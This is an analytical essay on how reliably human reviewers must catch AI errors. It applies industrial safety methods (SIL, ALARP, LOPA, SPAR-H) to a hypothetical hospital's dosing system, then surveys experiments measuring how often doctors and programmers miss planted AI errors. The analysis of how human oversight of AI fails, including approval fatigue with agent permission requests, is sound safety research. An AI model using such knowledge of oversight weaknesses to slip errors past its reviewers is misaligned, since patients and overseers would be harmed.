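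The choice of mode also changes the SIL. A pharmacist who sees ten lethal proposals a year and misses one in 1,000 passes one in a century, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. That rate is SIL 1 in the last column of the table, although the same pharmacist's PFD is in the SIL 2 band. The hospital can avoid the confusion by writing the requirement as a PFD and stating the number of demands it assumed.

Some overseers work in low-demand mode, much like an airbag. For example, an engineer may watch an AI system run a plant by itself and have to take over only once in five years. Daily work gives no evidence that the engineer would succeed in taking over, so the evidence has to come from drills.

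### Who decides what is tolerable

The hospital can't determine from this arithmetic whether 0.001 deaths a year is acceptable. HSE's approach to that question grew out of the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in eastern England. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk and wrote, according to HSE, that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". The resulting document divided risks into those that are unacceptable, those that are broadly acceptable, and those in between, which are tolerable only if they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, still uses these three regions.

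A hospital can't look up its own target in these documents. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* emphasises that it explains how HSE makes decisions and is not guidance for individual organisations. In industry, companies commonly set their own targets. That is harder to defend for a hospital, because it saves money by using the AI system while its patients bear the risk. Patients, or a regulator acting for them, should have a say in the target.

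Whether the hospital's target of 0.001 deaths a year is strict enough depends on which industrial yardstick is used. In an example from Foord and colleagues, the target for an event that kills up to three people is fewer than three occurrences in a million years. The hospital's target is over 300 times too lenient by this standard, which would require a PFD of 0.000003 for lethal doses, beyond even SIL 4. The compressor study also considered the yearly risk of death to the most exposed person, and treated a risk between one in 1,000 and one in a million as tolerable only if ALARP. If the hospital treats 20,000 patients a year and they share the risk equally, its target gives each of them a risk of one in 20 million, well below that range.

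Industrial targets like the first usually apply to one event at one site, where few people are exposed. The hospital makes 100,000 decisions a year about thousands of people. If it merged with a neighbour of the same size and kept the target of 0.001 deaths, the required PFD would halve, although no patient would be in more danger. A target per patient avoids this problem but doesn't limit total deaths. A supplier with 400 such hospitals could meet the target in each and still expect a death every two and a half years. It seems best for the hospital to limit the risk to each patient and for the supplier or regulator to limit the total.

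Whoever sets the target should also say what it covers. If the hospital allowed 0.001 deaths a year for each of 50 drugs, it would be accepting 0.05 deaths a year in total, even though each drug would meet its own target. In its principles for judging whether risks are ALARP, HSE expects organisations to look at the whole system instead of taking hazards in isolation.

Under British law, a risk that meets the tolerable frequency must also be ALARP. The leading case, Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), was about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner may leave out a safety measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the money, time or trouble it would take and the risk it would remove. HSE has no formula for how large a disproportion is gross, but believes that the disproportion required should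 rise with the risk. An organisation can't plead that it is short of money, or choose a less safe option because it is much cheaper. Chambers recommends setting the LOPA target at a level that is ALARP.

The required PFD is therefore a limit, and a check that meets it may still need improving. Suppose a pharmacist already meets the 0.001 requirement, and a free change to the screen would halve the misses. Under the ALARP principle, the hospital should make the change, after considering any risk it adds. HSE gives the example of a fan that protects workers by blowing fumes at the public, where the added risk has to be weighed against the benefit. If a change slows the check and delays urgent medicines, the hospital has to weigh that risk in the same way.

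For everyday hazards, HSE rarely expects organisations to work out risks explicitly, because they can follow established good practice. They have to work out the risks where no good practice exists. Most checking of AI output has no established good practice to follow, so a hospital has good reason to do the calculation even with rough numbers.

### How well anybody knows the AI error rate

The calculation assumes that the AI's error rate is known and constant, but it may be neither. Measuring a rate near one in 10,000 requires examining a great many proposals. If the hospital checked 20,000 old proposals and found two lethal ones, its best estimate would be one in 10,000. The true rate could easily be higher, because two lethal proposals are so few that chance strongly affects the count. The upper limit at 95% confidence is about three in 10,000, and at that limit the required PFD falls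 from 0.001 to about 0.0003.

The pharmacist's own record of corrections would give an even less reliable estimate, since it contains only the errors that the pharmacist caught. If the pharmacist missed half the lethal proposals, the AI system would look twice as safe as it was, and the hospital would set a weaker requirement for that same pharmacist. Someone other than the pharmacist therefore has to examine a sample of approved proposals.

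The hospital can't use a benchmark's accuracy figures instead. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions came in sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the team required four correct answers in a row on all four variants, the same models succeeded on an average of only 85.8% of the sets. The team built the test from questions that some model had already failed, so the hospital can't infer anything about doses from these rates. But they show that a single-try average doesn't show how errors are distributed.

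GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been random, it would have answered a question correctly four times in a row in about 91.5% of cases. The actual figure was 97.5%, so most of its errors fell on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. Different models also tended to fail the same questions. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A dosing system's error rate therefore depends heavily on which patients the hospital treats. If a model consistently misjudges doses for premature babies, its error rate will jump when the hospital opens a neonatal unit, even though the software hasn't changed.

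The software may change as well. Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Kelly and colleagues found that lowering this setting from high to low in Gemini 4 Carbon cut the share of sets on which it consistently succeeded from 80.5% to 63.1%. On mathematical and algorithmic questions, which are closest to working out a dose, the share fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. A supplier might make such a change to save money and consider it minor. During the study, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and routed requests to a newer model. The hospital should treat its estimate as valid only for the version, settings and patients it came from, and repeat the calculation when any of them changes.

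### Errors that repeat

Safety engineers distinguish random failures, such as a relay wearing out, from systematic ones, such as a design fault that appears every time the same conditions occur. A failure rate describes random failures well. HSE recommends spare components and regular tests to deal with random failures, and careful management from specification to maintenance, along with independent and diverse safeguards, to deal with systematic ones.

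The model errors that Kelly and colleagues found on nearly every try look systematic, so it is unclear whether a rate can describe them. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue that it can. Braband works for the rail company Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the testing company TÜV Rheinland. They reason that machine learning amounts to fitting a statistical model to data, so some wrong outputs are normal. Engineers treat faults in ordinary software as systematic and try to make them negligible through disciplined development. For AI, Braband and Schäbe would reserve part of the permitted rate of random dangerous failures for the model's errors.

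Braband and Schäbe's argument depends on conditions that are hard to meet. The training data must represent the situations in which people will use the system, and developers must either classify all of it correctly or be able to calculate the error probability well. They also consider whether a good record in use could replace analysis of the model. Supporting SIL 1 would take three million failure-free hours, and supporting SIL 4 would take 300 million. One dosing system would need about 340 years to reach the lower figure. A supplier with 400 hospitals could reach it in ten months, if the hospitals were similar enough and nobody changed the model in the meantime.

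A hospital can often treat a systematic error as random because its patients arrive at random. Suppose the dosing system always proposes a lethal dose for patients with a certain combination of kidney disease and heart medicine. If ten such patients come in each year at irregular intervals, the pharmacist faces ten demands a year, and the formula needs no other information about the error.

An average works less well when errors arrive together. If one update every ten years caused 100 lethal proposals in a week, the average would still be ten a year. But a pharmacist who found the first dose plausible would probably find the rest plausible too, so the misses would cluster. HSE considers society more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. The average is the same in both cases, so the hospital should set a separate limit for a single flaw that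 reaches many patients.

In the 2016 talk, Chambers cautions more generally that LOPA is a poor fit for complex systems because it assumes that layers fail independently, and that engineers who focus on quantifying human reliability can lose sight of finding better barriers. This warning is fair, and the inputs rarely justify stating a required PFD to more than one significant figure. That is enough precision to show whether a pharmacist is roughly adequate or far from adequate.

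Braband and Schäbe also remark that an assistance system normally needs no SIL if a human can always override it. On that view, the hospital could skip the calculation for its dosing system, since the pharmacist can reject any dose. But being able to reject any dose does not show that the pharmacist reliably rejects the lethal ones. If the hospital relies on the pharmacist instead of setting a requirement for the software, somebody still has to work out how reliably the pharmacist must reject lethal doses.

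### Weighing care against its cost

American negligence law can determine how much care is enough without setting a tolerable frequency of harm. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* (Htin) applies this formula to people who oversee AI.

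Suppose, again with invented figures, that the hospital's pharmacists miss one lethal proposal in 100, and that spending two more minutes on each proposal would reduce this to one in 1,000. The extra time would prevent 0.009 deaths a year. If the hospital values preventing a death at $10 million, the benefit is $90,000 a year. Checking 100,000 proposals would take about 3,300 more hours, which costs $250,000 at $75 an hour. Under the Hand formula, the hospital does not have to do the extra checking, because the cost exceeds the benefit.

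The methods give different answers for this case. If the tolerable frequency is 0.001 deaths a year, the hospital must meet that target whatever the cost, either by providing the extra checking or in another way. Under the ALARP principle, the answer depends on whether a cost 2.8 times the benefit is grossly disproportionate, which HSE has deliberately left undecided.

Severity classes can remove the disagreement between the three methods. If all the lethal errors fall among 10,000 proposals for high-risk drugs, the pharmacists can spend the extra two minutes on each of those and skip it for the rest. The cost drops to $25,000 and the benefit stays the same, so the extra checking is justified under all three methods.

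The Hand formula has the advantage of making an organisation consider what safety costs and where the money would do most good. But it sets no upper limit on harm, so a hospital could let a patient die every year and still satisfy it if checking were expensive enough. The formula can also require more than a tolerable frequency does, since a cheap precaution is still worthwhile after the hospital has met its target.

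The formula doesn't avoid the problem of unknown error rates either. Htin points out that P is hard to estimate for AI and proposes that organisations report failures and near misses to a central database. Insurers could help, because they see accidents at many firms and price P × L in their premiums. The burden can be just as uncertain. Htin argues that when a hospital uses an AI system to detect patterns in scans that doctors can't see, the burden of checking its output "effectively approaches infinity". A court using the formula might then conclude that nobody was negligent, however many errors went uncaught.

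The required PFD handles that case better because it depends on the harm and the error rate, not on how difficult the check is. If doctors can't see what the AI system detects, their PFD is close to 1, and the calculation shows that they don't meet the requirement.

The most sensible order for a hospital is to set the tolerable frequency of harm as a limit first, then compare costs and benefits to decide how far below that limit to reduce the frequency. This is close to how HSE's three regions work. It also prevents a hospital from using the cost of a pharmacist's time to justify a level of harm that its patients would not have accepted.

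## How much reliability a person can be credited with

The hospital in the running example needs a pharmacist who misses no more than one lethal dose in 1,000. To judge whether a person can be that reliable, it needs to know how much credit to give the pharmacist, where credit is the PFD an analyst may assume for a barrier. Process safety has long-standing conventions for crediting a plant operator who responds to an alarm, and the lowest PFD they allow is ten times the hospital's limit.

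### The usual figures

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten, a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1. A company that takes exceptional care over alarm management, instructions and training, and keeps reviewing them, may achieve a PFD of 0.01 at best. HSE offers no data for either figure, so they are best understood as conventions that experienced engineers find reasonable.

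A pharmacist as reliable as a typical operator would barely meet the hospital's requirement for minor errors and would miss the one for lethal errors by a factor of 100. Counting the nurse as a second barrier would relax the lethal requirement to 0.01, but the hospital would then be relying every day on the best performance HSE thinks possible.

These figures cover only the person. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, requires a company to specify the availability and reliability of any human action that forms part of such a system, and to include both in its calculations (IEC, 2003). Availability means somebody is there to act. It would matter most if the dosing system went ahead unless somebody objected, because every unstaffed hour would then count as a failure of the barrier.

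*Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, an article on the engineering website Control.com, lists what a company should record about a human action, including the indication that prompts it, the time allowed, and the probability of success, based on analysis or tests. A hospital could easily record the time allowed for checking a dose, but it would have more trouble with the indication, because nothing on the screen shows that a dose is wrong.

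### Two classes of safety alarm

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* divides the alarms that protect against major accidents into two classes by how much risk reduction the company claims for them.

| | Lower class | Higher class |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's name | Low integrity safety instrumented alarm function | Safety instrumented alarm function |
| PFD | 0.1 or more | Under 0.1 |
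| Risk reduction factor | Up to 10 | Over 10 |
| Counts as a safety instrumented system under IEC 61511 | No | Yes |

Alarms in both classes need more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than ordinary ones. Inspectors judge the lower class by a separate HSE guide, *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*. Engineers commonly call these functions "sub-SIL", meaning below the lowest safety integrity level (SIL). In the higher class, the alarm and the operator together must reach at least SIL 1.

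The class depends on the PFD of the whole function. *Safety Related Alarm*, a short definition from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), an industry body, explicitly includes the operator's action in that total. An operator with the usual credit of 0.1 therefore can't be part of a higher-class alarm, because even perfect equipment would leave the total at 0.1. If the operator and the equipment each failed one time in 20, the total would be 0.0975, which only just qualifies. With HSE's best figure of 0.01 for the operator and the same for the equipment, the total would be about 0.02, a fiftyfold reduction in risk.

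For the higher claim, HSE refers companies to EEMUA's alarm guide, which calls for an alarm system built to SIL 1 or 2 and normally independent of the system that controls the process. These alarms must look different from all others, take the highest priority and stay in view while they are active. The operator needs training and a written procedure for each alarm, and the response must be "simple, obvious and invariant". The company must also state and verify the workload and performance it claims for the operator.

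An invariant response is the same every time. Refusing to approve a dose and phoning the prescriber could be invariant, but working out the correct dose for a patient with failing kidneys is not. A hospital that wanted to claim high reliability for its pharmacists would do well to define their safety task as stopping wrong doses, and to treat working out the correct dose as separate work.

HSE left operator reliability out of its alarm guidance because the methods for assessing it need experts to apply them and are open to user error. A company that wants to claim more than a tenfold reduction has to make its own case that the operator is reliable enough.

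### Conditions for a credit of 0.1

Bridges and colleagues, of the consultancy Process Improvement Institute, are stricter than HSE in one respect. In a layers of protection analysis (LOPA), they never credit a human response with a PFD below 0.1, and they allow 0.1 only under conditions taken largely from a 2015 industry guideline.

The response has to be independent, meaning that no single failure can disable both it and another layer of protection. Operators whose error started the problem get no credit for catching it, because the tiredness, distraction or mistaken belief behind the error may still be there. In the hospital, a pharmacist who typed in the wrong weight shouldn't get credit for noticing that the dose is wrong for the patient's weight.

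The person must also be able to prevent the harm in the circumstances where it would arise. At a chemical plant, for example, the operator must be strong enough to close the valve and have a procedure that covers start-up as well as normal running. A pharmacist may be able to prevent harm on a weekday morning but not at 3 a.m. on a Sunday night, when nobody can supply a missing blood test result.

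Every alarm response needs a written guide that covers what to do immediately, how to decide whether the alarm is real, and how to find and fix the cause. Bridges and colleagues expect a site that claims a failure probability of 0.1 to keep drill records showing that its workers can do the task in time, or to validate the claim in another way. They reject some companies' belief that having a procedure and a training programme is enough. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, explains that operators often have no time to look up a procedure once the alarm sounds, so they must practise until the response is automatic. That may take one drill per operator per alarm per year.

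Finally, somebody has to audit the procedures, the training and the test results, typically after the first year and every five years after that.

### How much time the person needs

Bridges and colleagues call the time before an upset turns into an accident the process safety time. Operators can't use all of it, because their actions take time to work and they need time to get out of harm's way. The maximum allowable response time runs from when a measurement crosses the alarm limit to the last moment when acting would still help. It should usually be no more than half the process safety time. It should also be over ten minutes if the operator has to go out into the plant, and over five if everything can be done from the control room.

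The person must detect the problem, decide what to do and do it within this limit. Bridges and colleagues allow five minutes for the decision in a simple process that needs little or no diagnosis, and ten in a complex one. Both figures assume a clear signal and a written aid. If detection takes one minute, the decision ten and the action six, the response takes 17 minutes, which fits a limit of 20 minutes but not one of 15. Detection can take much longer. An operator who would find the fault only by walking past it on a round made every four hours needs at least four hours for detection alone.

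More time makes a correct diagnosis more likely. Bridges and colleagues cite a 1983 handbook which suggests that staff in a nuclear control room have a 90% chance of diagnosing a fault correctly in ten minutes and a 99% chance in 40. Those percentages correspond to PFDs of 0.1 and 0.01, the same as HSE's typical and best figures.

A site can claim 0.1 without any calculation if all of the following are true:

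- the operator has at least 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act;
- there are explicit criteria and instructions for the response;
- a critical or emergency response doesn't involve several people;
- the operator gets feedback on whether the action is working.

If any of these conditions is false, the site has to calculate a probability of failure on demand (PFD) or collect its own data. The pharmacist would fail the first condition. In principle there is no deadline, because nothing leaves the pharmacy without approval, but a pharmacist with 40 prescriptions an hour has a minute and a half for each.

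Bridges and colleagues give no decision time for a novel fault that the operator has to diagnose. They class it as "Beyond LOPA" and allow no credit for it. This is awkward for AI oversight, because a person is most needed for unforeseen errors. A pharmacist may well catch a strange error that no software would have caught, but the hospital has no basis for predicting how often this will happen, so it can't lower its estimate of expected deaths to account for those catches.

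### Calculating a figure for one task

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to fail at a task under particular conditions. One widely used method is SPAR-H, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005. The analyst starts with a basic error probability, 0.01 for a diagnosis or 0.001 for an action, and multiplies it by a number for each condition that makes errors more or less likely.

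Bridges and colleagues adapted SPAR-H for chemical plants. Their version has a single starting value of 0.0008, which they consider the lowest possible human error rate. They label it a rate per year but use it as a probability for each response. They also add a factor for practice, based on P, the number of times a year that one operator practises the response or does it for real.

Practice factor = (250 ÷ P)^0.6 + 0.4 × (P ÷ 1,000)²

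For an operator who practises once a year, the first term is about 27.5 and the second is negligible, so the PFD is 0.0008 × 27.5 = 0.022. The benefit of practice is large at first and then diminishes.

| Practice per operator | Practice factor | PFD if all other conditions are normal |
|---|---|---|
| Once in ten years | 109 | 0.087 |
| Once a year | 27.5 | 0.022 |
| Once a month | 6.2 | 0.005 |
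| 250 times a year | 1.0 | 0.0008 |

Conditions are rarely all normal. Suppose the operator practises once a year, the task is moderately complex because it takes more than one person, and the operator is slightly tired from working more than eight hours a day. Suppose also that the site has no standard rules for spoken communication, such as repeating an instruction back.

| Condition | Multiplier | PFD so far |
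|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 0.0008 |
| One practice a year | 27.5 | 0.022 |
| Moderate complexity | 2 | 0.044 |
| Slight fatigue | 2 | 0.088 |
| No rules for spoken communication | 3 | 0.26 |

With the first three conditions, the response still qualifies for a credit of 0.1. Adding the fourth raises the PFD to 0.26, and Bridges and colleagues give no credit for anything above 0.1. The site could regain the credit by adopting communication rules, which would probably cost far less than another automatic shutdown system. The method may be most useful for finding improvements like this.

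Bridges and colleagues regard the example's slight fatigue and lack of communication rules as normal in the process industry. They also regard it as normal for written procedures to be no more than 75% accurate. That factor has a multiplier of 20, which would by itself raise the PFD from 0.022 to 0.44. They write that very few sites have every factor at 1. An organisation therefore shouldn't assume a PFD of 0.1 unless it has taken special steps to support its reviewers.

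Applying the method to the pharmacist is harder, because it isn't clear what counts as practice. Suppose five pharmacists share the hospital's 100,000 proposals and ten lethal errors a year. If only a lethal error counts as practice, each pharmacist gets two a year, for a PFD of 0.014. If every check counts, each gets 20,000, and the second term of the formula becomes very large, raising the PFD to 0.13, too high for any credit. Bridges and colleagues don't explain the second term, but it may represent inattention caused by repetition. They also have a separate multiplier of 5 for a boring task that needs full attention for more than 45 minutes, which could apply to a pharmacist who spends an afternoon approving doses. They designed the formula for alarms, so neither result is a real estimate for a pharmacist.

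### How uncertain these estimates are

Two competent analysts could assess the same operator on the same task and disagree about whether the barrier counts, because the result can depend on a single judgement. If the operator has more than twice the expected time, and more than 20 minutes, Bridges and colleagues let the analyst choose a multiplier anywhere from 0.5 to 0.1. In the example above, a multiplier of 0.5 would reduce the PFD from 0.26 to 0.13, which earns no credit, while 0.1 would reduce it to 0.026, which passes easily.

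Simple multiplication can also push the probability above 1 if there are enough adverse conditions. The original SPAR-H corrects for this when a task has three or more. In the example, the correction lowers the PFD only from 0.26 to 0.21, so the response still gets no credit.

Much of the underlying evidence is expert opinion. For IDHEAS, a later method, the NRC had a panel of experts estimate the error probabilities. The method assumes nuclear control-room crews who have trained together and have set roles, which is very different from a pharmacist working alone. Liao writes in *Insights from Pilot Testing of the IDHEAS HRA Method* that one purpose of IDHEAS was to reduce "unnecessary and inappropriate variability" in the results of human reliability analysis. This suggests that the results of earlier methods depended too much on the individual analyst.

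Drills provide better evidence, although Bridges and colleagues would double the error rate seen in a drill to allow for the stress of a real event. Without drill data, it seems safest to trust a calculated probability of failure on demand (PFD) only to within a factor of ten. A PFD of 0.088 isn't meaningfully better than 0.1, and a PFD of 0.005 isn't enough for a hospital to conclude that its pharmacists are 20 times more reliable than the typical operator.

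### From alarms to AI review

All of these figures describe people who respond to alarms or other signs of trouble in industrial plants. An organisation that wanted to use the figure of 0.1 for somebody who reviews AI output would need an argument like this:

1. In a well-designed system, a trained operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm about one time in ten.
2. Reviewing an AI system's output is the same kind of task, because a trained person receives information from a machine, judges it and acts.
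3. The reviewer's working conditions are at least as good as the operator's.
4. An analyst may therefore credit the reviewer with a PFD of 0.1.

The first premise is a convention, but a reasonable one. An organisation can check whether the third premise is true and act if it is false. In some ways a reviewer is better off than an operator, because the reviewer doesn't have to fear an explosion or find a valve in the dark.

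The second premise is the weak one. Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands report that the International Society of Automation defines an alarm as an audible or visible sign of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. HSE counts the sensors and the alarm display as parts of the function, along with the operator. Equipment has therefore found the problem and drawn attention to it before the operator gets involved. A wrong dose usually looks like a right one, so the pharmacist has to detect the error as well as respond to it. Even the drills that Bridges and colleagues use as evidence began by handing the operator a card that described the alarm, so they didn't test whether the operator would have noticed it.

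A reviewer stops an error only by noticing it and then responding correctly.

PFD = 1 − (chance of noticing the error × chance of responding correctly once noticed)

| Share of errors the reviewer notices | PFD if 90% of responses are correct | PFD if 99% of responses are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 70% | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The alarm figure of 0.1 belongs in the top row. A defender of the argument could fairly reply that rejecting a dose is much easier than bringing a chemical reactor under control, so the right-hand column applies. But the reviewer would still have to notice about 91% of harmful errors to reach 0.1. We would need experiments on AI review, not alarm conventions, to find out whether people do that.

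The two tasks also encourage opposite habits. An alarm normally means that the operator should do something. In the hospital, only one proposal in 10,000 is potentially lethal and most of the others are fine, so the pharmacist learns that approving is nearly always right. HSE advises companies not to raise an alarm for anything that doesn't deserve the operator's attention, whereas a review queue that contains every proposal includes many that don't.

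A wrong AI proposal is more like a faulty gauge than an alarm. If a tank is overflowing but its gauge shows a normal level, the reading gives the operator reason to believe that all is well. Nuclear analysts can estimate the probability of such failures with the cause-based decision tree method, which includes a branch for misleading information. If the procedure warns that the reading may be wrong, the probability of failure from this cause is 0.003. Without a warning, it is 0.01 for operators trained on that specific situation, 0.1 for those with only relevant general training, and 1, or certain failure, for those with neither. The method is still in use. EPRI (2026), the American electricity industry's research institute, considered the misleading-information branch in a worked example, although the branch didn't apply to the actions in question.

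Those numbers are for control rooms, and a hospital shouldn't use them in its own calculation, but they do suggest what would help. If the hospital knows that its dosing system tends to misread units, it can warn pharmacists on the screen and train them on real examples. It can't do this for an error that nobody has seen before. For such errors, the method assumes certain failure, and Bridges and colleagues likewise give no credit for novel faults.

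The alarm figure applies best when something else detects the error first. Suppose a separate program compares each dose with a published maximum and flags any that exceed it. A pharmacist who receives a flag is responding to an alarm, so a credit of 0.1 is reasonable if the other conditions hold. The program's misses add to the PFD. If it flags 95% of lethal overdoses and the pharmacist deals correctly with 90% of the flags, the PFD is about 0.15, or lower if the pharmacist also notices some of the overdoses the program missed. The program would not catch a dose that is dangerously low, or one that is below the published maximum but too high for the particular patient.

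Until the hospital has evidence of how often the pharmacist catches unflagged errors, it should give the check no credit and use a PFD of 1 in the calculation for lethal doses. It should still keep the check, and look for other ways to prevent the one death a year that this PFD implies. A pharmacist who stops 70% of lethal doses prevents most of the deaths, and HSE's lower alarm class can credit such a barrier with a PFD of 0.3, whereas Bridges and colleagues would give it no credit in a LOPA. HSE's approach makes more sense once somebody has measured the 70%.

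## How often people catch AI errors

Researchers measure how often people catch AI errors by planting errors in a system's output and counting how many the reviewer misses. The share missed approximates the PFD. In experiments that report enough data to calculate it, that share ranges from just over a third to almost nine in ten.

The hospital in the running example assumed a PFD of 1 for lethal doses because it had no evidence that its pharmacists would notice them. These experiments come closest to such evidence, although none tested pharmacists checking doses.

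### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The approximate probability of failure on demand (PFD) was 0.80 for inexperienced readers, 0.75 for moderately experienced readers and 0.55 for very experienced readers.

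Experience therefore helped, but not enough. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department (DBMI), reports a similar pattern among nearly 800 people who used an AI tool for skin conditions. The tool explained its reasoning fluently, and users with clinical training were much less likely to be misled by it, though some still were.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied a system that got worse as people used it, unlike the mammography system, whose suggestions were wrong at a steady rate. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. But it was right on 90% of the first ten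 recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with an image from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so they stopped 58% of the errors, for a PFD of about 0.42. With only two possible answers, a coin toss would have given a PFD of 0.5. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants said without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

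Half the participants had to classify each recording themselves before they saw the AI's answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected this step, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, to help. In the last block, this group had a PFD of 0.48, against 0.35 for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The difference is less than twice its standard error, so judging first may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that it helped. The group's unaided classifications stayed about as accurate throughout, but participants abandoned some of the correct ones after seeing the AI's answer. Their confidence in themselves fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants may have doubted their own judgement when they should have doubted the AI.

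A hospital could make its pharmacists work out each dose before they see the AI's proposal. That might preserve their skills, but on this evidence the hospital shouldn't claim a lower probability of failure on demand (PFD) for their check.

### Advice and drafts from language models

The heart-sound system gave one-word answers. Language models also give reasons, which can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

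Physicians in that group put the right diagnosis first 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the group with sound advice. If the average covers all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three where both had sound advice, the first group was right on about 62% of the flawed cases, a PFD of roughly 0.38. But according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all. If those who didn't consult it did as well as the group with sound advice, those who read the flawed advice got about half of the flawed cases wrong.

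A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce the problem. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians evaluated six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, which again gave wrong advice in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half. That average combines cases with sound and flawed advice, so it can't be used to calculate a PFD. The result does support the idea that people do better when something else flags a suspect output first.

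Approving a draft resembles the pharmacist's task more than diagnosis does. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, which gives a PFD of 0.65 to 0.75. Medical Economics reports that 19 of the 20 physicians sent at least one reply containing an error.

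The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. They edited roughly another three in ten but sent them with the error still in place. A hospital that counted edits as proof of careful review would therefore overestimate how carefully its staff check drafts. The physicians were no worse at catching missing information than false statements. They caught about a quarter to a third of each, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

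### Learning from results

A reviewer who misses an AI error at first might still discover it from patients' outcomes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with an AI system that had labelled fictitious patients as having high or low sensitivity to a drug. The labels were meaningless, and in the first experiment 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Each of 105 physicians saw 60 of these patients one at a time, decided whether to give each one the drug, and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

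The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled "high" and 56% of those labeled "low", and they rated it as more effective for the "high" group. For each physician, that difference in treatment would leave about five more of the 30 "low" patients ill.

In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug was useless, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "high" group and 37% of the "low" group. They rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 on a scale from 0 to 100, when the correct rating for both was 0.

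These experiments don't give a PFD, because the physicians faced one false classification, not a series of separate errors. They also had no medical history to consult and no warning that the system might be unreliable, and Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to real decisions. But the physicians had immediate and complete feedback, which a pharmacist almost never gets. The feedback may have failed to help partly because the labels affected what the physicians saw. A doctor who rarely treats the "low" group sees few of its patients recover after treatment, so the label seems right.

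This is a reason for the hospital not to rely on patient outcomes to reveal a systematic flaw. If the dosing system always proposed too little of a drug for one group of patients, pharmacists could see hundreds of these patients' outcomes and conclude that the drug works poorly for them.

### Approving an AI agent's requests

AI agents that write software often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Most requests are harmless, and a programmer may see hundreds in a day. This leads to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

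The largest measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. One permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, which gives a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.86. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests, for a PFD of 0.95. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

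The result should be treated with caution because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also used the study to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which caught 89% of the same commands. But even if people working on their own projects caught three times as many as the testers did, the PFD would still be very high.

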